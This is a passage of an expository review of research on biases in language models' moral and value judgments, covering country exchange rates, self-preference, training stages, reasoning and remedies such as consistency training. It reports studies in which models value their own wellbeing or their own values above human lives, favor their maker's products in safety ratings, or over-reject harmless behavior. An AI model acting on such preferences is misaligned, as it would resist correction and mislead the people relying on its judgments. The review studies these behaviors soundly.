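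The size of such a ratio depends on more than how strongly the model favors one country. Suppose that the logarithmic curves for two countries have the same steepness $a$ but different values for a single life, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Then $N$ lives in the first country are worth as much as $M$ lives in the second when

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

If $a$ is 1 and the values of a single life differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is ten to one. If $a$ is 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of about a hundred to one. A low $a$ means the number of lives has little influence on the model's choices, so a model that largely ignored numbers could have a very high exchange rate between two countries even if it only mildly preferred one to the other.

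GPT-4o's ranking of countries runs opposite to ordinary in-group favoritism, if its in-group is its maker's country. But the ranking came from forced choices, and GPT-4o expressed no preference between countries when a later test let it answer neutrally.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rankings stay the same when the task changes. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices with no stated task and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before answering.

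One experiment used 50 outcomes, from winning money to nuclear war. Their overall ranking was very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is expected, since almost any model will rank curing Alzheimer's disease above owing a dollar. The ranking was less stable for the 14 outcomes involving human lives (averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions). The table shows how closely each model's rankings of these outcomes agreed between tasks.

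| Model | Average correlation between tasks | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A model could nearly reach a correlation of 0.80 without ranking the regions consistently. If it always ranked averting a death above adding a year of life, and otherwise put the seven regions in a random order for each task, its rankings would still have an average correlation of about 0.75. By this rough yardstick, the Llama and Qwen models ranked regions little more consistently than chance, while Mistral and Claude ranked them in a fairly consistent order.

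Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's exchange rates depend on context. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The average shift between two tasks was smaller, at 1.55 times. They didn't test GPT-4o, and they defined the rate differently from Mazeika and colleagues, as one outcome's utility divided by another's. Their results therefore don't show how much the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives would change with context.

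Another of their experiments asked which of two countries has cooler people, better vibes or a more interesting culture, among other things. These questions test whether a model favors its maker's part of the world, though they aren't moral questions. On the subjective questions, Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen all leaned toward the Global South, meaning poorer countries such as Kenya and Peru. All five models moved toward the Global South when writing a video script and toward richer countries when they had no task.

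For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the country rankings in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the questions and 5% for changing the temperature. Earlier studies mostly varied the wording or layout, so their robustness checks would have missed most of this variation.

A model writing for Reddit may be predicting what a Reddit user would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such predictions from a change in the model's own preferences. If it is predicting, the result resembles what happened to GPT-2 after the partisan tweets, because the model's point of view depends on the kind of text it is writing. The same would be true when it answers a question with no stated task.

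### Donations near and far

One experiment did find a preference for culturally closer victims. In his donation test, Raiyan varied whether victims lived somewhere culturally near to an American audience (such as the United States), further away (Eastern Europe) or distant (sub-Saharan Africa). He matched the descriptions for age, detail and severity of need. The models gave an average of $4.08 to nearby named victims and $3.80 to distant ones, an effect size of d = 0.30. When the prompt gave only statistics, the gap was 8 cents, with $2.88 for nearby victims and $2.80 for distant ones.

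The models' bias runs in the same direction as human in-group favoritism, and its size is close to the d of 0.24 for American donors choosing between American and Russian children. But Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single identified victim only when the victim belonged to their own group. In the models, naming the victim raised gifts by $1.20 for nearby victims and by $1.00 for distant ones.

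Raiyan attributes the preference for nearby victims largely to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to nearby victims and $2.76 to distant ones. If all 16 models had equal weight, this model would account for about 11 cents of the 28-cent gap, so some of the others must also have favored nearby victims, though by much less. Several models couldn't show a preference because they gave everyone the full $5.

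These results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's low ranking of American lives, but the models were mostly different, and so were the tasks. Unlike a bare comparison between countries, a charity appeal in English usually addresses a donor in a rich country, and a model that continues the appeal may adopt that donor's sympathies. To find out whether the task explains the difference, a researcher would have to give one model both tests with the same countries.

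### Models that favor themselves

The clearest case of models favoring their own group is in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025). The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favored themselves on 87% to 98% of the words, putting their own name next to pleasant words and the other name next to unpleasant ones.

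The preference nearly disappeared when the researchers sent GPT-4o the same task through OpenAI's programming interface, where it favored itself on only 51% to 53% of the words. They suspected this was because the website adds a hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT, while the programming interface does not. Adding a line that correctly identified the model raised the figure back to between 91% and 94%. When the line falsely identified GPT-4o as Gemini or Claude, the model favored GPT on less than 1% of the words. When the line identified it as Kingo, an invented model, it favored Kingo.

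This resembles Tajfel's experiments, in which schoolboys favored a group they had only just learned they belonged to. Of all the results on models and groups, it comes closest to human in-group favoritism, because the preference changes when the membership does. It may have the same source as the warmth after "We are", since people tend to write favorably about themselves.

Lehr and colleagues then tested whether the preference affects decisions. In one case, a hospital asks how safe a medical chatbot is, and the description includes which company's model powers it. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

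| Rivals compared | What GPT-4o is told it is | Chatbot powered by GPT | Chatbot powered by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| GPT and Gemini | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |
| GPT and Claude | ChatGPT | 4.61 | 4.36 |
| GPT and Claude | Claude | 4.50 | 4.66 |

GPT-4o always gave the higher rating to the chatbot that shared its supposed identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. It rated its rivals' chatbots slightly safer even when the prompt correctly identified it as Gemini, though the gap was wider when the prompt gave it a false identity. In related tests, the models rated security software that used one model or another, and a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed its competitor. Across all three kinds of decision, the models significantly favored the option linked to their supposed identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

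The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues argue that they are statistically large because the models' ratings vary so little, but such low variation is a reason to distrust Cohen's d here, which reached −46.6 in the word task. Each decision also relied on a single story, with each version repeated about 240 times.

The models might have been playing the role the prompt assigned. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. This is evidence against deliberate role-play, although a model could fail to follow the instruction for other reasons, as people do when told to be impartial.

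None of the main experiments requires a model to make a moral judgment. The medical case comes closest, because a biased safety rating could put patients at risk, but it involves a conflict of interest about a product and doesn't show that a model would excuse wrongdoing by its own side. Researchers could test that by describing the same misconduct by the model's maker and by a rival company, then comparing how much the model blames each.

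Favoring one AI product over another also differs from favoring AI systems over people. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AI systems' wellbeing above that of some people. They measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, which have no clear meaning for a language model, so GPT-4o's choices in favor of itself are hard to interpret.

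Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that such rankings can also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, and in two when it was writing a video script. It put the human life first in all seven when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no stated task.

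## Comparisons of models before and after each stage of training

A finished model's biases could come from the text it learned to predict or from the later training that turned it into an assistant. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing models that share one stage of training and differ in another.

### Llama before and after tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and Centaur, which other researchers made by training the 70-billion-parameter base model on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that the training data included over 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Dolan reports that the instruction-tuned version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and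 colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

Centaur also had further training after pretraining, so it should have these biases too if extra training of any kind produced them. It does not, so the cause is more likely to be something specific to chatbot training.

The base model's apparent lack of bias is harder to interpret. People favored inaction in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, so a base model that imitated people well would favor it too, though less strongly than the tuned version. A base model that wasn't responding to the question might produce "yes" and "no" about equally often, which would look like a lack of bias.

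*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers counterexamples to the claim that Centaur can simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur's lack of strong biases is therefore weak evidence that it judges moral cases as people do.

Broader comparisons also suggest that assistant training moves models away from human behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 on a large collection of human responses to psychology experiments. The tuned versions predicted people's choices less accurately in every family, at every size and with every training method. They also did worse with their usual chat format than without it, so the format alone accounts for some of the difference. Centaur, by contrast, agreed with people much more closely, even on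 tasks that weren't in its training, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. These results don't show that tuning makes models more biased, because a model can also become less like people by losing a human bias.

### Tuning and the named child

Raiyan's donation test of March and April 2026 included base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes. The table shows each version's average donation out of $5.

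| Model | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | 0 |

Raiyan concludes from the larger pair that instruction tuning amplifies the identifiable victim effect, because d nearly tripled. But the gap in dollars grew by only 13 cents. d rose mostly because the tuned model's answers varied less. Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one. The $5 limit may also have hidden a wider gap in the tuned model.

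Tuning had a much clearer effect on overall generosity, raising the 70B model's gifts by $1.89 for the named child and by $1.76 in response to the statistics. The base model already favored the named child, so tuning can't be the only source of that preference.

The 8B pair shows little about either question. The base version often failed to answer in the required format, so few of its gifts were usable, and the difference between those gifts could easily be chance. The tuned version always gave the $5 maximum. Raiyan warns against drawing any conclusion from the base version's result, but later cites the pair as support for his conclusion.

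### Swapping the finetuning data

Itzhak and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. They began with two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the data used to tune them. The table shows three bias scores before and after the original tuning, on the scale from −1 to 1. The certainty effect is overvaluing sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by its logic.

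| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

OLMo and T5 differ in both their pretraining and their finetuning data, so either could explain why their scores moved in opposite directions on two of the three measures. To find out which, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, a method they call *cross-tuning*. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which cause chance differences between training runs.

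They then measured 32 biases in each tuned model and treated the scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. If finetuning data determines a model's biases, models tuned on Flan should lie close together whatever their base model. If pretraining does, models built on T5 should lie close together whatever their tuning. The *silhouette score* measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

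$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ is the average distance to the models in the other group. An average near 1 means two tight, separate groups, and an average near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by finetuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

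Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of finetuning data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to other models, and models with the same finetuning data were about 4% closer. Most of the variation in bias patterns comes from something else. Part of it is chance, because some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another.

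To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The average bias scores of their tuned models correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

### Whether the findings conflict

Before-and-after comparisons show when a bias appears, while cross-tuning tests why tuned models differ from one another. On belief bias with valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, and tuning moved T5 to 0.50 and OLMo to −0.32. The bias became visible only after tuning, but pretraining seems to have set its direction, which can't be seen from the before-and-after scores alone. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' tuning data, most models built on T5 still had positive scores and most built on OLMo still had negative ones.

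Cross-tuning also can't detect a bias that every instruction dataset teaches. If tuning on either Flan or Tulu-2 made a model 20 points more likely to answer "no", all four combinations would have the bias, so it wouldn't distinguish models tuned on one dataset from those tuned on the other. A comparison with the base models, like Cheung and colleagues', would reveal it.

The studies also looked at different biases and different training. Itzhak and colleagues mainly used Malberg and colleagues' questions about management decisions, and they tuned models to imitate written answers. They didn't train the models on raters' preferences, the step that Maier, one of Cheung's coauthors, suspects lets biases through. The two findings are therefore compatible. The direct evidence suggests that omission bias and the yes–no bias in moral dilemmas come from chatbot training, but nobody appears to have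 repeated the cross-tuning experiment with moral dilemmas.

Tuning could also make an existing bias visible simply by making a model more decisive. In Huang's formula, the effect of the wording depends on the strength of its pull, $m$, and on how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other, $s$. With $m$ at 0.2, an otherwise undecided model's support for the action differs between the two wordings by about 10 points when $s$ is 0.95 and by 46 points when $s$ is 0.2.

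Huang found values of $s$ from 0.03 to 0.95 among current models, so differences this large occur. He didn't compare base models with their tuned versions, but the more uniform gifts of Raiyan's tuned 70B model would be expected if tuning made it more decisive. Fitting $m$ and $s$ separately for a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning strengthens the pull or only makes it easier to see.

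### Imitation, ratings and refusals

The simplest explanation for a human-like bias is that the model imitates human text. If charity appeals usually tell the story of one child and then ask for money, a model learns that generosity follows such stories. If this explanation is right, the bias should appear in the base model and resemble the pattern in its training text. The warmth of sentences beginning "We are" fits well, because Hu and colleagues found it in both web text and base models, and training on partisan tweets changed whom the models praised. The 70B base model's preference for a named child also fits.

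Imitation explains the yes–no bias poorly. According to 404 Media's figures, the gap between answers to the two wordings was more than twice as large in every model as in people. If models simply copied human judgments, their gap should be about the same size as people's.

Another possible explanation is that raters prefer sympathetic or cautious answers. Suppose one reply gives Rokia $5 and describes her suffering, while another gives her $3 and discusses cost-effectiveness. If raters usually choose the warmer reply, training will make such replies more common. Raiyan proposes this mechanism, but he didn't examine any ratings. His figures support only part of it, since tuning increased the 70B model's generosity toward statistical victims almost as much as toward named ones. A preference for generosity in general would explain that result just as well as a preference for moving stories.

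Ratings could also fail to correct a bias if raters see each answer on its own. One rater might approve when a model advises against leaving a call to help a roommate, and another might approve when it advises against staying on the call. Both answers sound sensible alone, so neither rater would notice the contradiction. This fits Maier's argument, as Dolan reports it, that people's ratings aren't enough to detect such biases and that developers should test directly for inconsistent answers. Separate ratings could explain how the yes–no bias survives training, but not what created it.

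Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, and this refusal training might also have made them too ready to say "no" to moral questions. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) offers indirect evidence that caution can spread in this way. After reading certain stories, several models, including Llama-3-8B and Claude 3, increasingly rejected or misjudged harmless everyday behavior. But the stories triggered this change, so the result doesn't show that refusal training was responsible.

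Huang's results count against the idea that refusal training creates a general habit of rejecting proposals. A model with that habit should still prefer the negative verdict when labels such as A and B replace "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned most toward "no" in his study, but it had no detectable preference for either verdict with neutral labels. Refusal training could still have taught it to favor the word "no".

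Several newer models have the opposite preference. With neutral labels, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini favored the affirmative verdict in at least some settings, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. Their developers still train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal training alone can't determine which verdict a model favors.

### What a pair of models leaves open

Meta made the tuned version of Llama from the base version by adding training on example answers, preference training, safety training and a chat format. Any of these, alone or in combination, could explain a difference between the two versions. Raiyan acknowledges this and calls his comparisons of base and tuned models suggestive rather than proof of cause. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues could not attribute the lower omission rates of larger models to size alone.

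Open models allow a finer comparison. A researcher could give the same paired dilemmas to the versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training and see when a bias appears. If omission bias jumped after preference training, the researcher would know which stage to examine, but not whether its new examples or its new training method caused the jump. To test the effect of refusal training, the researcher would have to run the same stage with and without examples of refusals.

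A researcher comparing models this way would also need several training runs of each kind, because Itzhak and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the size of a bias. Companies usually release only one finished version of a model. If Meta had repeated the tuning of Llama 3.1 with a different seed, the omission bias might have been noticeably stronger or weaker.

### Models trained to reason

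The effects of reasoning training are hard to isolate for the same reason. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, which differ in more than their reasoning. In Himmelreich's tests, the gap between reasoning models and other models largely depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer match, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. In Raiyan's donation test, V3 gave more for the named child than in response to the statistics, and R1 did the opposite. Reasoning training may have reversed the preference, but V3 and R1 also had different instruction data.

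*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang et al., 2025) compared 14 reasoning and general-purpose models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 27 unusual trolley problems, such as whether to destroy the *Mona Lisa* to save five people. The reasoning models were more decisive but not consistently closer to the majority view in millions of public votes. Each model answered only once for each combination of dilemma and instructions, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

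Many recent models let the user switch reasoning on and off without changing the trained model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) used this switch to test five models on 100 moral scenarios, asking each question three times in each mode. The models gave a verdict and chose a label, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological" (based on duties), for the moral theory behind it. The table shows how often the most common answer changed when reasoning was on, and how much reasoning each model did.

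| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Theory labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed the verdict, and the table may overstate its effect because some of the changes are probably random. Even within a single mode, the three answers to the same prompt disagreed about the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and about the theory label on up to 22.

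Claude's stable verdicts are also weak evidence about careful reasoning, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Gemini still reasoned a little in its "off" setting, so the difference between its two modes was smaller than an on/off contrast.

Madur found some signs that reasoning makes models agree more. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. But he chose those scenarios because agreement was low, and random variation alone would tend to raise it on a second test. On the other 79 scenarios, the models had been unanimous, so agreement could only fall, and it fell on four.

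The evidence on consistency within each model is thin. The models judged ten sets of three scenarios, and the scenarios in each set differed only in a detail such as someone's nationality or race. Reasoning reduced the number of sets with conflicting verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one each. The total reduction, which Madur calls substantial, was four sets across five models. On ten pairs of paraphrases, every model was consistent on at least nine without reasoning, and reasoning made Claude and DeepSeek inconsistent on one pair each.

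Huang's much larger experiment gives better evidence on whether reasoning changes a model's verdicts or only makes them more stable. For Claude Opus 5, at least, reasoning mostly reduced the influence of the wording and changed the underlying judgment little. With maximum reasoning, its numerical ratings of the dilemmas moved by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 and became more consistent across different ways of asking. Its yes–no gap shrank by 28 points, compared with 31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still had a gap of about 21.

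Other models improved less or got worse. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option but not its bias toward a particular word. GPT-5.4-mini's yes–no gap was almost zero without reasoning, 19 points at a middle setting and 11 points at the highest. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap stayed between 7 and 9 points at every setting, but its hidden preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 22, an improvement that a test of the ordinary gap alone would have missed.

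Turning reasoning on doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. A study that compared "low" with "off" for these models would find almost no effect of reasoning, because they would rarely reason in either condition.

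## Attempts to remove the biases by prompting and by training

Reasoning before answering makes some models' moral verdicts less dependent on wording and others' more dependent on it. Researchers have also tried more specific remedies that change the prompt or the model. A lower bias score doesn't show that a remedy works, because the remedy may have replaced the bias with its opposite or may help only on cases like those used to develop it.

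### Four prompts against omission bias

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to OMIT's answer-only prompt on the eight models in their main test. In the first, they told the model to think step by step before answering. In the second, they asked for a tentative answer, then the strongest case for the opposite answer in one sentence, then a final answer. In the third, they asked for a tentative answer, then told the model to imagine the same situation with the default reversed before answering the original question. In the fourth, they told the model to state its general position as a moral principle, without using "yes", "no" or the question's verb, and then apply it. The table shows the averages as percentages.

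| Prompt | Omission | Action | Consistent | Omission minus action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 | 23.8 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 | −0.3 |
| Argue against a first answer | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 | 35.1 |
| Imagine the reversed default | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 55.4 |
| State a principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

Thinking step by step cut the omission rate by more than half, and stating a principle cut it by about a third. The other two prompts raised it.

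The omission rate alone makes the successful prompts look better than they are. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 0% and still contradict itself on every scenario. Gemma-3-27B shifted toward "yes" when it thought step by step. Its omission rate fell from 29.8% to 3.7%, but its action rate rose from 4.6% to 23.4%, so the share of scenarios it judged consistently rose by only 7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B almost stopped giving two "no" answers when it stated a principle first, but it became less consistent overall because its pairs of "yes" answers rose from 4.6% to 19.4%.

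When thinking step by step, the models on average answered "yes" to both questions about a scenario as often as they answered "no" to both. But they still contradicted themselves on 28% of the scenarios, and individual models leaned in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini still favored inaction by 21 points, while Gemma-3-27B now favored action by 20.

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also distorts the average for stating a principle. Its omission rate rose from 49.1% to 89.6% under that prompt. Across the other seven models, the rate fell from 27% to 11%, about the same as with step-by-step thinking.

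Lee and colleagues think the successful prompts work because the model chooses a moral basis before it answers. In one scenario, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. One version asks whether to report the colleague, and the other asks whether to withdraw a report that is about to go in. Llama-3.1-70B originally answered "no" to both. When it reasoned step by step, it weighed the harm to the patients in both versions and chose not to report the colleague in the first and to withdraw the report in the second.

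The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Lee and colleagues followed up 517 cases in which a model had said "no" twice. With step-by-step thinking, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 became two "yes" answers. The models used the language of principles or duties in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that became two "yes" answers and 45% of those that stayed the same. Such language was therefore associated with a change from two "no" answers, but not with consistency in particular. A model judges the two versions in separate conversations, so it can appeal to relieving suffering in one and to respecting life in the other.

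The failure of the reversed-default prompt is more surprising, because comparing the two versions should expose the contradiction. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the tentative answer, which later reasoning may only rationalize. But if the models had merely stuck to their first answers, the result should have stayed near the original 30% rather than reaching 57%. Something else in the prompt must have made the models more likely to answer "no", and testing a version without the tentative answer would help identify it.

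OMIT can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", so a prompt may have changed only the preference for "no". Lee and colleagues tested the prompts only on the 218 contested scenarios, so their results don't show whether the prompts would change sound verdicts on easy scenarios.

### Reasoning, lessons and comparisons in donation tests

Raiyan tried several ways to change how much models favor a named child. Every prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer as a person would. In the largest experiment, which had 8,238 usable answers, the prompt also told the models to think step by step about particular things before choosing a donation.

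| What the model was told to think about | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the gift's impact, the number helped and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings, suffering and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

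Raiyan treats the second row as standard chain of thought and the last as a utilitarian version. The standard version more than doubled the gap in dollars, so less varied answers don't fully explain the rise in d. The larger gap is odd because the standard instruction already mentioned how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. Models also reacted very differently to this instruction. GPT-OSS-20B came to favor the statistics strongly (d = −1.10), while Granite 3.3 8B showed no gap.

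Raiyan suggests that sympathy builds as a model writes, each step reinforcing the last, but acknowledges that he didn't examine the reasoning itself. The prompt may have prevented much of that reasoning, because it required an exact format that began with the donation and ended with a brief explanation. A model that followed the format would have chosen the amount before writing any reasons, unless it reasoned separately beforehand. The instructions may therefore have worked by telling the model what to care about, whether or not it reasoned.

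Whatever the cause, this experiment is a reason not to rely on a general instruction to "think step by step". That instruction reduced omission bias in OMIT, but a more detailed version increased the preference for a named child in this experiment.

Teaching models about the bias also backfired. Raiyan gave them the lesson that Small and colleagues had given to people. The models' gifts to the named child stayed the same, but their gifts in response to the statistics fell by 18 cents, widening the gap from 36 cents to 54. Raiyan compares this to the human result, but people had cut their gifts to the girl. Only GPT-OSS-20B reduced its gifts to the named child without giving less in response to the statistics.

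Nearly all the models recognized the bias when asked, so ignorance of it can't be the reason. They may instead have been playing their role well, since the prompt told them to answer as a person would and the lesson then told them that people care little about statistics. The size of the change is also uncertain. In two of Raiyan's other experiments, the gap under ordinary prompts was only 16 or 17 cents, less than half the gap he found here before any teaching.

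Raiyan also reports that showing the two appeals side by side reduces the bias, but his figures don't support this well. When each prompt contained one appeal, the models gave $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 in response to the statistics. When they could divide $5 between the two causes, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the millions affected, so the gap grew from 16 cents to $1.19. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because money given to one cause now left less for the other, but this doesn't explain why Rokia got nearly twice as much.

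In another experiment, the models did a warm-up task before the donation request. They gave the named child $2.84 after five arithmetic problems and $3.35 after five questions about feelings, such as what they feel when they hear the word "home". Gifts in response to the statistics hardly differed between the two warm-ups. Raiyan lists arithmetic as a remedy that cuts the bias by 84%, but that figure compares it with the emotional warm-up, and no group went without a warm-up. In his other experiments, the named child received about $2.94 to $3.00 under ordinary prompts. By that rough benchmark, the questions about feelings raised gifts to the child much more than arithmetic lowered them.

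### Removing a bias or installing a theory

Only the utilitarian instruction removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts in response to the statistics. That is a better outcome than the one from Small and colleagues' lesson, which made people consistent by getting them to give less.

But the instruction also specified what the models should value. Under most moral theories, it is wrong to give a child more only because her name is known. The theories differ on whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to save five people, and an instruction to maximize total welfare implies that it is. Raiyan recommends putting utilitarian reasoning into the standing instructions of systems that allocate aid. Such a system might treat named and unnamed victims alike, but it might also stop giving priority to the worst off whenever helping them costs more.

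The models don't seem to have fully adopted utilitarianism. A strict utilitarian who had just earned $5 from a survey would probably give all of it to starving children, but the models gave a little over $3. The instruction may only have made them consider the number of people in need.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by replacing the utilitarian instruction with one about duties or fairness. If that also closed the gap, the remedy would not depend on utilitarianism. To measure the utilitarian instruction's side effects, she could also give it with unrelated dilemmas and count how many verdicts change.

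Lee and colleagues' principle prompt mostly avoids this problem by letting the model choose its own principle, but the model may then choose different principles for the two versions of a case.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Prompts have been less effective against framing effects. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations to stress a different value, change the time horizon of the consequences or make the options more vivid. These changes altered an average of 28.6% of decisions in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

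Much of that figure is ordinary instability, because plain paraphrases changed about 18% of those three models' decisions. In the moral dilemmas, only the rewrites that stressed a different value clearly changed more decisions than paraphrases did in all three models (33% to 43%, compared with 12% to 14%). Some of these rewrites also seem to change the facts. For example, one turns a post with "harmful ideology" into a "contested idea", which drops the claim that it does harm.

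Hwang and colleagues report that existing remedies, including prompts, made the models more sensitive to framing. Their own method, VALIGN, changes the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. It anchors the decision to a stable set of values, shifts the numbers toward the option that fits those values, and filters out patterns linked to time horizon and vividness. With VALIGN, the models changed fewer decisions under all three kinds of rewrite. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of closed models don't have.

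### How consistency training works

A remedy in the prompt has to be included every time, whereas training changes the model itself. A short search found no experiment that trained a model specifically to remove a framing effect, order effect, omission bias, identifiable victim effect or in-group favoritism from its moral verdicts. Lee and colleagues leave training against omission bias to future work. Hu and colleagues trained models on edited tweets, but this changed how the models wrote about groups rather than how they judged them.

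The most promising candidate is *consistency training*, which teaches a model to respond the same way to versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. Researchers have used it mainly against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. James Chua and colleagues introduced one form, bias-augmented consistency training, in 2024. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

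The researcher first asks a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and records the model's answer. She then adds an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that the user likes the answer 5, and trains the model to give the recorded answer even when the cue is present. Because the training target is the model's own answer, nobody has to write a correct one.

The same steps would suit order effects in moral judgment. The researcher would record the model's verdict on the switch case in a new conversation, then present a harsher case before the switch case and train the model to give the recorded verdict anyway. Starting a new conversation for each case takes less work, but training could help when one conversation has to contain many cases.

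Irpan and colleagues applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models became less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested, and their accuracy on a broad test of knowledge didn't fall. The improvement transferred to questions from a different collection than the training questions, although the cue in both was a user's suggested answer.

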